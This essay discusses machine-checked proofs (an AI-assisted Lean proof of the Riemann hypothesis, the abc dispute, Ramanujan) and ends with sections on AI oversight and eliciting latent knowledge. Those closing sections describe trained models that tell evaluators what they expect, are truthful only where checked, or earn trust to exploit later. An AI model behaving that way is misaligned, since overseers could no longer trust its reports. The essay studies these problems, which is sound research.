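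The zeta function grows without limit near s = 1 and has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib's version has a value at 1 that nobody deliberately chose. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formulation of the hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unconnected with primes. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, whose work on the formal statement appears in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), showed that the value is about −0.98. The current version requires that s is not 1 anyway.

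All this happened before Alpöge had a proof, so he could not have changed the statement to suit his argument, and the experts who examined it had no stake in whether he succeeded. Fukui calls them the theorem's effective referees. That seems right for the first of Buzzard's questions, the one a kernel cannot settle.

A further check avoids the zeta function. Maier reports that combining the proof with an existing formalization yields Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,877. The inequality involves no complex numbers or zeros, so a reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can check the statement of the inequality instead, and needs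 only the classical theorem that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

The archive's other main theorems have had less scrutiny. They include versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, three of these statements came with the release and not from Mathlib. Two of them cover only points whose real part is strictly greater than 0. They would be false if they included points where it is exactly 0, because some L-functions have zeros there. Rubinstein wrote an explanation of why all five theorems mean what they should, but that amounts to a few days' scrutiny, compared with years for the hypothesis itself.

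### Statements that need new definitions

Most theorems cannot be stated as briefly as the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib's existing definitions. In a post on Xena, Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code outside Mathlib. His other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October 2026. The theorem is that each of these groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The file containing the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of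 the sporadic groups.

He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is less circular than it sounds, because if a definition had described one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. The argument rules out mistakes that make a theorem false, like the zeros in Fermat's equation, but not mistakes that leave it provable, like the misplaced "not". For example, if a definition were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the classification would be true and easy to prove. Someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out, though this is far more manageable than reading 250,000.

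Sometimes the Lean code is correct but proves a different theorem from the one in the headline. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard calls the corollary itself impressive. But a reader who knew only that the paper "has a Lean proof" would wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

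An unproved assumption can also be part of a theorem's statement, where the list of axioms doesn't show it. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics as an outsider, had submitted a paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, said there almost certainly was one, and suggested that he formalise the argument in Lean. When he tried, he could not formalise one step. In his manuscript, he had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, and inferred that their values are never square numbers. That doesn't follow, because t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet at t = 0 its value is 1, which is a square number. Fukui wrote the missing claim into his Lean theorem as a condition, and Lean accepted the result with only the standard axioms. He has proved that if the claim holds, there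 is no such magic square.

Fukui's case also shows that formalisation can test an author's own grounds. Before the formalisation, he believed he had a justification, and the reviewer had good reason to suspect a fault but could not locate it. Having to write down every assumption showed Fukui exactly what he had failed to prove.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

Alpöge had expected others to simplify his argument, and they began within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition is roughly 150 times shorter than the original, at 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code. Most of the first proof's length was therefore avoidable, unlike the length of Boolos's first-order derivation. Because the statements had not changed, nobody had to review their meaning again. Rubinstein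 reports that all 794 files compiled and that six kernels had accepted the new version by the next day, after a five-hour run.

At ten seconds a line, a person would need about eight working weeks to read the compact edition, and nobody should expect to understand it at that speed. Code short enough for a person to read is still far from an explanation. The shortest proof is also not always the easiest to follow, and the readable edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

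The idea behind the proof goes back to Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem, showing that a curve over a finite number system has few points of a certain kind. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of these points, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m, and a larger m gives a better bound. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Ideas from a simpler case led Alpöge and Claude to imitate repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, and Alpöge singles out this length as the choice that would astonish other mathematicians.

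Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and places nearly all the difficulty in one estimate. The chains of theta lifts lead to an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes, which holds at every point between Y and Y^1.5 for arbitrarily large values of Y. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns come in pairs symmetric about the point 1/2, so a zero with real part below 1/2 would imply another with real part above 1/2. All of them must therefore have real part 1/2. The last two stages are fairly standard, and a mathematician can follow them without understanding how the estimate arises.

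Rubinstein has gone further into the estimate. His guide for the zeta function, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality and two supporting estimates, and derives the two estimates from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. A reader can check by hand how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from these thirteen, but must still rely on the Lean proof for the hardest part.

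A complete prose account of the proof may now exist. Lausson (2026), in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, reports that a Google employee posted a 43-page version, written with Gemini, in ordinary mathematical language. As of 30 November, no mathematician had reviewed it.

The Lean certificate does not cover any of these texts. A prose account is a separate, less formal argument, and it can contain mistakes even when the formal proof it describes is correct. This apparently happened with a result that OpenAI had announced about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose October paper Torres summarises, compared the written and formal proofs and found that they did not correspond. Someone checking the 43 pages would still have to check the argument itself, though she would at least know that the conclusion is true.

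A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, could read the draft but had not yet settled whether the proof worked after months on it, whereas the correctness of Alpöge's proof was settled in a day even though no expert could read it. Within about eight hours of Vakil's post, readers had written to him about problems they had found in Masullo's argument with the help of AI models, and he added a note to say so.

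### Thurston's view of proof

William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, and that they value a proof mainly for what it helps them understand. He also held that the reliability of mathematics does not come primarily from formal checking. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had similarly traced confidence in a theorem to a social process in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it.

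Fukui replies that correctness no longer has to wait for any of this, at least for problems with an agreed formal statement. The events of November support him, and they are stronger evidence against Thurston's second claim than against his first. Mathematicians became confident in Alpöge's theorem because it had been formally checked, before anyone had taught or simplified it. There was still a social process, but much of it had happened earlier, when people argued over Mathlib's definitions, and the rest was largely running programs and comparing results. By contrast, the disputed proof of the abc conjecture passed peer review without winning general acceptance.

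Thurston's first claim seems unaffected. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration among many mathematicians, and made a human-readable proof one of its goals. This suggests that mathematicians want more than a certificate. Fukui calls the lack of human understanding an "understanding debt". He argues that someone has to work out why the proof works, because only people who understand a method can apply it elsewhere. Unless a person understands why a chain of √X theta lifts works, nobody can use the idea on the next problem.

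That last argument is the weakest part of his case. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude then outpaced him and proposed the length of the chain, in a part of mathematics he has not mastered. If models come to do more of this on their own, the next problem may also be solved without waiting for human understanding. Mathematicians would then want that understanding only for Thurston's own reason, that they would like to know why the theorem is true.

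## The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

A refereed journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture in 2021, but few number theorists outside a small circle accept it. He wrote it for human readers, and fourteen years later they still disagree about whether it works.

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so d is 30. The conjecture, as O'Neil (2012) states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, is that for every ε above 0, only finitely many triples a, b, c have c greater than d^(1+ε). The triple 3, 125, 128 meets this condition for ε = 0.4 but not for ε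 = 0.5, since 30^1.4 is about 117 and 30^1.5 is about 164. The conjecture would be false with ε = 0, because the triples 1, 9ⁿ − 1, 9ⁿ all have c greater than d.

The abc conjecture would have many consequences, including most of Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor. Then d is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so d² is less than z⁶. If n is 6 or more, d² is also less than zⁿ, so the triple (xⁿ, yⁿ, zⁿ) is an exception for ε = 1, and the conjecture allows only finitely many of those. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), the mathematician Dorian Goldfeld once called the conjecture, open since 1985, the most important unsolved problem in the study of whole-number solutions to equations.

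### From four papers to a journal

In August 2012 Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), posted four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and said that they proved the conjecture. In 2015 many specialists in neighbouring fields met in Oxford to try to understand the papers, but made no breakthrough. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, which they believed no small modification could repair. Mochizuki rejected their reading. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He is its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision to publish.

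The committee dealt with the conflict of interest, but it gave outsiders nothing new to check, because a journal's acceptance conveys the referees' verdict without their reasons. Mathematicians also know that such a verdict guarantees little. Fukui cites Melvyn Nathanson, who thinks most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed, and interviews in which editors of leading journals described judging importance quickly, then checking correctness slowly and fallibly. Refereeing can work very well. In 1993 questions from Nick Katz, a referee, exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it within about a year. But in that case Wiles and Katz came to agree that something was missing.

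### What each side thinks the other has missed

The dispute concerns a comparison between two copies of one number system. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture in which each whole number in one copy is matched with its Nth power in the other. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25, whereas 2² + 3² is 13.

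If the height of a number is its logarithm, taking an Nth power multiplies the height by N. Mochizuki says that IUT can bring both copies into a common setting, where the height h and its multiple Nh differ by no more than a limited error E. If so, h is at most E/(N − 1). With N = 10 and E = 18, h could not exceed 2. The actual argument concerns the heights of elliptic curves, curves given by certain cubic equations. Each abc triple has such a curve, and a good enough bound on its height gives the conjecture. Mochizuki compares the heights in Corollary 3.12, so his proof fails if that comparison is illegitimate.

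Scholze and Stix think the copies are only copies, so they can drop the labels that keep them apart. Without the labels, h and Nh are the same quantity, which is possible only if h is 0. James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, shares their concern. In the comments on Woit (2025), *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he gives the analogy of someone who puts the two sides of an equation with a syntax error on separate computers so that no error message appears. The message appears when they run the whole equation on one computer. Another commenter, David Roberts, compares the labels to names that two people insist on writing on their own copies of the complex numbers.

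Mochizuki replies that this simplification discards what the theory is about. The copies share their multiplication and certain groups of symmetries. His algorithm uses only this shared material to reconstruct parts of both number systems, up to some controlled vagueness. He compares the reconstructions, so he never has to treat a number as equal to its own Nth power. He complains that Scholze and Stix left the algorithms out.

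He is right that refuting a simplified version refutes the original only if the simplification keeps everything relevant. Boyd answers that few people will go on to study the algorithms if the setup already produces a contradiction. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist with a long-standing interest in IUT, concluded after talking to experts that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication, and he regards the proof's status as unresolved. His view is a reason not to treat the 2018 report as final, but it is not evidence that Corollary 3.12 follows. Kirti Joshi holds that Mochizuki's argument has a gap and that Joshi's own theory fills it. Woit notes that both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi.

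### Why more reading did not settle it

Mochizuki describes a vicious circle. When he tells mathematicians that the disputed logic is simple, they find it inconceivable that such a deep result could follow from it. They want a transparent summary before they spend years studying the papers, but he thinks nobody can understand a summary rigorously without studying the papers. This is a fair description of the deadlock, but the same deadlock could occur if an author were sincere and mistaken.

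Most disputes over alleged errors in proofs end quickly. A mathematician commenting as DL on Woit's post recalls pointing out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. The authors typically thought for a couple of days that DL had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap. The usual process therefore depends heavily on authors conceding, and it has no obvious next step when an author doesn't.

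Mathematicians also spent less time studying the proof after 2018. Kedlaya says that community efforts stalled, partly because progress was slow and partly because so many people believed that Scholze and Stix had found a fundamental inconsistency. He limited his own study too. Mathematicians who disbelieve the proof because of the same report have not each checked it independently. The same caution applies to supporters who learned the theory from its author.

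### Attempts to formalise it

By 2026 both camps had reasons to try a proof assistant. On 31 March ZEN University in Japan announced Project LANA, whose team had been working in earnest since September 2024 to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry, the surrounding field, and to test IUT. Its core members include Kedlaya, Mochizuki's RIMS colleague Yuichiro Hoshi, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led the formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Topaz says that the team had approached one point from several directions and could now state it precisely enough for Lean, but could not get past it. He did not know whether the proof had a gap there or the team's own understanding fell short.

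Hoshi's job was to explain IUT to the others, above all how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In his statement, he reported with regret that many of them still felt "some insurmountable wall" there. This seems the most telling evidence in the dispute, because the team was neutral, had a willing expert to teach it, and worked for a year and a half, yet got stuck at the step that Scholze and Stix had singled out. The project presented an interim report on 17 July, and *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), ZEN University's notice of the event, still lists remaining issues among its subjects.

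Mochizuki's own group has also been writing Lean code. The group had divided the disputed step, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, into two parts by inserting an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the published papers. In April Mochizuki described skeletal code for the second part, not yet fit for release. He says the code records the logic in a form nobody can negate. But a critic could accept every line of it and object instead to the first part, on which the group was still working.

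He also values Lean more for communication than for verification, and says that the code's success depends on how well its readers understand the basic setup. That gives up much of Lean's advantage, since its kernel can check a finished proof whether or not anyone understands it. The LANA team has contributed some foundations of anabelian geometry to Mathlib, but according to Fukui, nobody had formalised Mochizuki's argument as of November.

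### Is acceptance a social process?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, simplify and use its proof, and will probably find any serious error, rather than by checking a formal derivation, which hardly anyone writes. They concluded that formal verification could never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics, because verifications are so long and tedious that nobody would read or discuss them.

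This fits the abc case well as an account of how proofs come to be accepted. The journal accepted Mochizuki's proof, but the mathematical community did not. Grigori Perelman, by contrast, never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal. He posted it in three preprints in 2002 and 2003, and mathematicians accepted the result after other teams had written long accounts that filled in his arguments. Mochizuki's proof has survey articles and defenders, but no independent team has produced an account that persuades the sceptics.

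O'Neil takes the social view further. She holds that an argument that convinces only its author is not a proof, and that the author has a duty to convince others. The duty is a sensible rule about who should do the work, but the first claim is a poor definition of proof. Mochizuki's circle is convinced and most other specialists are not, so the same argument would be a proof for one group and not for the other. Whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 does not depend on who is convinced, so Leite's distinction between justifying a belief and convincing an audience applies here.

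Mathematical communities have also accepted false results. The Italian school of algebraic geometry won wide admiration between the 1880s and the 1930s for theorems whose foundations later proved unsound, and David Mumford refuted one of Francesco Severi's claims. Like any checking procedure, the social process can accept false results and reject correct ones, and in the abc case it has largely stopped. The Riemann hypothesis is a strong counterexample to the conclusion about formal verification, at least within mathematics.

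### Fukui's magic squares

Fukui's failed proof about magic squares, grids of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same total, shows how formalisation can prevent a dispute. The reviewer who advised him to use Lean had not searched his sixty pages for an error. The reviewer reasoned that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. Fukui describes the reviewer's judgement as a forecast rather than a finding.

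Fukui had never written any Lean, and AI coding agents wrote most of the code. His argument was an induction on the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. He completed the cases with up to two such primes, and the claim he had failed to prove belongs to the general step. Anyone continuing the work can now start from that claim instead of from the beginning of the argument.

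Like the LANA team, Fukui got stuck at an identifiable step, but he could draw a firmer conclusion because he was formalising his own argument. When he found no proof of the claim in his manuscript or in his head, he knew that he had none. The LANA team can say only that it has no proof of the disputed step, and Mochizuki can reply that he has one. The attempt by Mochizuki's group could therefore be more informative than LANA's, particularly on the passage from 3.11 to 3.11.5.

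### What a failed check is evidence of

A failed check counts more heavily against an argument the more likely the check was to succeed if the argument were sound. Suppose someone gives Mochizuki's proof an even chance of being right, and that no checker would ever pass a bad proof. If a lone referee who could follow a sound proof this difficult one time in twenty reports failure, that person's estimate should fall only to about 49%. If a team that would have succeeded half the time reports failure, it should fall to 33%. These rates are invented, but they show why LANA's difficulty matters more than a casual reader's confusion. The 2018 report is a different kind of evidence because it gives a reason why the step cannot work, which others can examine.

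Failed attempts to formalise a proof cannot show that its author has no justification, as the mathematician Timothy Chow points out in a comment on Woit's post. If Mochizuki has a correct proof, someone who understands it and knows Lean can formalise it and end the controversy, but he can always blame the formalisers or the software if nobody manages to. Only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture itself would refute him, and Chow doubts that anyone believes there is one. Chow still thinks that a failed attempt costing several million dollars would persuade most onlookers.

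On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture along with several other famous problems. *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the release consisted of 41 files. None contains a proof, and Lean's placeholder "sorry" stands where each proof should be. Alpöge said that the proofs would be out soon. Once they are, independent kernels can check them as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, and the conjecture may be settled within days. A successful check would show that a justification exists in Lean, but not that Mochizuki's papers contain one. It would also rule out the one formal refutation that Chow allowed, a disproof of the conjecture itself. Anyone still interested in the 2012 proof would have to go back to the step between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12.

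## Ramanujan's theorems: right answers without a stated argument

Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled about 3,900 results, mostly equations, before he died in 1920 at the age of 32. Unlike Mochizuki, who published a long argument that most specialists do not accept, Ramanujan usually gave no argument. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims.

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story about how Ramanujan solved a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the puzzle is to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The answer is number 204 on a street of 288, where each side adds up to 20,706. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside itself without end, that covers every such street of any length. One that works is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)).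 Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70 and so on, and every second one describes a street. For example, 17 is one more than twice 8, and 12 is twice 6, so 17/12 gives house 6 on a street of 8. When a friend asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind". His explanation contains no argument that a listener could check, although anyone can check the house number by adding.

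In January 1913 Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent pages of theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who asked for proofs. In his reply, which Hardy printed in the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, Ramanujan wrote that in his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + … adds up to −1/12, and that Hardy would point him to the lunatic asylum for saying so. Instead of offering proofs, he asked Hardy to verify the results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis". Hardy later concluded that Ramanujan had reached all his results, right or wrong, by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction", and that Ramanujan could not explain the process coherently.

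### Could ordinary reasoners know what he knew?

Zhu asked whether HCH, the imagined scheme of people delegating parts of a question, could have all the knowledge of an AI system that finds theorems the way Ramanujan did. Zhu doubted it, partly because no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style. The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that the people in HCH would have to work out how the system finds theorems and then reason the same way. Dai thought this could take far more resources than running the system, and might even require a new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

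The question uses a concept from *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), in which AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define what it would take for an overseer A to understand everything that a computation C "knows". Christiano finds A's beliefs by asking it questions and taking the answers at face value. Because C may not answer questions, he allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If C plays chess, one can assume it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. If C outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, one can say C knows the number is prime.

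A commenter objected that an imperfectly rational agent's outputs alone do not determine its beliefs, so the interpreter is choosing them. Christiano's proposal does not need a single correct interpretation, because A has to do at least as well as the beliefs that every reasonable method ascribes to C. Silly ascriptions do not make this harder, since beliefs are hard to match only when C has done real work to make them accurate. But Christiano does not define "reasonable", and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the proposal.

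He also needs a way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too much to ask for a more accurate estimate of every quantity. A forecaster who sees clouds at dawn rightly raises her estimate of the chance of rain, but on some days it stays dry, and she ends up further from the truth than a colleague who never looked outside. Christiano therefore adds a judge, from whose point of view the comparison is made. The first set of beliefs dominates the second if, for every X and Φ,

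E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of beliefs, each a list of estimates of every quantity, and E without a subscript gives the judge's expectations. X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that is 1 if a theorem is true and 0 if it is false, and E₁[X] is the first reasoner's estimate of it. Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two lists, and the vertical bar means "given". Christiano limits Φ to simple properties, roughly those that depend on the approximate values of finitely many estimates. The equation requires that, whatever information of this kind the judge learns, she expects X to equal the first reasoner's estimate on average.

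Suppose the judge learns that HCH gives a theorem a probability of 0.9 and the Ramanujan-like system gives it 0.2. If HCH dominates the system, the judge must settle on 0.9. If she settles on 0.6 instead, she thinks the system's estimate reflects information that HCH's does not, so HCH does not dominate the system.

No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, since some computations are always more sophisticated than it. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with an overseer A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if each A[C] dominates every set of beliefs that a reasonable method ascribes to C. He is mainly interested in cases where A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C.

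This definition does not mention proofs or reasons. Christiano writes that he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", so he compares sets of beliefs instead. However, the definition relies on a judge, whose trust can depend on something like justification. Two programs may give identical estimates, one by doing a long calculation and the other by repeating a number that somebody typed in. A judge who knows how each program works may trust only the calculation, even if the typed number happens to be right. The judge's own knowledge matters too, because A[C] must know every fact that she knows. Christiano suspects that a better definition would avoid this dependence on the judge by addressing justified belief directly, but he thinks philosophers have not made enough progress on it for his purposes.

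### Methods that work for no known reason

An overseer cannot ignore reasoning just because she doesn't understand it, since it may be accurate. Christiano gives the example of a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It compares tables of numbers that obey certain consistency rules, picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries), and reads the forecast from the top corner. The other entries amount to beliefs about other things, but nobody has labelled the rows and columns.

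A person can learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good. To learn what other knowledge the program contains, she has to guess what each row of its table stands for, then check whether her guess explains both the consistency rules and the successful forecasts. Christiano does not expect her to find an argument that the method works. Such an argument might be much longer than the method, much harder to find, or nonexistent. He hopes a careful enough reasoner could interpret the table anyway, though he calls this discussion speculative.

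Dai asked whether overseeing a model requires reverse engineering all of it, which would make training little more than slow programming by hand. Christiano answered that an overseer needs to understand only the knowledge the model contains. Fitting a straight line to data, for example, probably produces no knowledge that the user lacks, so the overseer has nothing further to extract. A reasoner may likewise use an intuition simply because it works. More is required when the intuition also implies things that nobody can check against its track record. Suppose mathematicians come to trust Ramanujan's intuitions because proofs keep confirming them. If the same intuitions suggest further facts that nobody can prove, the existing proofs do not directly support those facts.

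Christiano thought that ordinary probabilistic reasoning could often deal with this. The record supports the claim that the process produces true statements in general, including in cases nobody can check. But it equally supports the claim that the process is right only where someone can check it. Suppose there are three hypotheses about a process, with the starting probabilities below, and the process then gives 20 correct answers to yes-or-no questions.

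| Hypothesis | Before the checks | After 20 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9% | 90% |
| Right only where someone can check | 1% | 10% |
| Right half the time, by luck | 90% | Less than 0.001% |

The record all but rules out luck, but "always right" is still nine times as likely as "right only where someone can check", just as it was at the start. Another thousand successes wouldn't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict every success. If the two had started out equally likely, each would now have a probability of about 50%.

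Dai worried about that outcome, especially in a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. If a scheme uses 100 processes, and each has an independent 99% chance of always being right, the chance that all 100 are always right is about 37%. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He added that a process that is right only where someone checks is probably not catastrophic unless it is also working to push the whole system off course. He agreed that the hard case is a process that tells the truth to earn trust it intends to exploit later.

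His question about the 50% is fair. The hypothesis that a reasoner is "right only where someone can check" is usually strange for a human mathematician, since the truth of Ramanujan's equations did not depend on which ones Hardy had time to prove. It is much less strange for an AI model, because human checks shape the model during training. The reply about catastrophe is less convincing, because an engineer who relies on a false claim about a bridge can cause a disaster even if nobody intended to mislead her.

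### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano used the term "inaccessible information" for facts that a model may know but that training cannot easily make it report. On his informal definition, information is accessible if a person can check it directly, given other accessible information, or if it comes by transfer, when the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides the new information. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow's weather by simulating the atmosphere might also predict next month's. Christiano considers transfer unreliable.

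What Alice will say is accessible, because one can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking may not be. A bank statement is accessible, but whether the money is there may not be. His list also includes arguments, whose persuasiveness is accessible but whose correctness may not be.

Suppose a model has learned a great deal about Alice's mind to predict what she says, and developers train it to answer the question "Is Alice happy?" They want it to translate what it has learned about her into words, but they can reward only answers that look plausible and consistent. The model may instead learn to give whatever answer the trainer will like best. Christiano thinks this policy could be easier to learn, because it needs only a rule for replacing each question with one about the trainer's reaction, whereas honest translation requires a new way to put what the model knows into words. A weak model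 would predict the trainer's reaction badly and lose reward, but once a model understands people well, pleasing the trainer earns at least as much reward as honesty.

Christiano himself points out a gap in the argument. A policy can be short to describe and still take more computation to run. To please the trainer, the model may have to work out the truth and then decide what to say, so reporting the truth could take less computation. He did not see how to exploit this without also making models less capable.

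People could avoid the problem by relying only on what they can check, but he expects they would lose a lot by doing so. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. The company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu developed the problem further in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains their distinction between a direct translator, which reports what the model internally represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence.

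Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express the problem mathematically, using diagrams that show what affects what and what each party can observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. If a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, the referee is honest but not truthful. Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty.

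Trainers can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose engineers label 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty, and get ten wrong in a way that an agent can learn to predict. An honest agent that judges every piece correctly will match 990 labels, while one that predicts the engineers' labels will match all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make such learnable mistakes, every agent that performs as well as possible in training is dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

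Their main theorem covers the better case, in which all 1,000 labels are correct and both agents score perfectly. If some code outside the training data would fool the engineers, a training method that favours neither agent may produce the one that predicts the engineers' verdicts. This is much like the problem with a perfect track record, where two hypotheses fit all the data and differ only where nobody has checked.

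The word "impossibility" in the title makes the result sound stronger than it is. The theorem shows that training can produce the dishonest agent, but not how likely that is. It applies to training methods that do not favour any agent over others that perform equally well, but real methods may do so. Christiano's argument about which policy is easier to learn is about this possibility, and it remains unsettled. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals as well as its answers. In another respect, the theory understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. The stock-market program with its unlabelled table shows how that assumption can fail.

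Some researchers are trying to influence what kind of agent results from training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind it faces. When the model is in use, it would be asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The proposal relies on evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the developers have to hope that the model correctly extends the pattern from worse evaluators to better ones.

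Others test whether a model's reports match its behaviour. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of having a disease but recommends treatment for only one group, and that group turns out to have the disease more often. Its recommendations contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proves that no agent of the roughly rational kind it defines could really believe those probabilities and act that way. But a model that passes the test may still be misreporting, and the test requires knowing who was really ill, so it cannot be run on questions that nobody can settle.

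*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) avoids that last limit because it compares a model's responses with one another. It inferred a model's belief about an event from many responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power could be recovered from a single stated probability. The figure was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. This is good evidence that capable models can summarise the beliefs they act on. It is weaker evidence against a human simulator, which could give consistent answers and act on them while describing the world as its trainers see it.

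### Is a track record a justification?

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give an argument for it. On this view Ramanujan was justified in believing most of his equations from the start, though Leite would ask whether he could defend them. Another person can also argue explicitly from Ramanujan's record that the process has been right whenever anyone checked, that the new claim is of the same kind, and that it is therefore probably true. This inductive argument justifies the claim, though not in any formal system of mathematics, and a person can check it without understanding the process.

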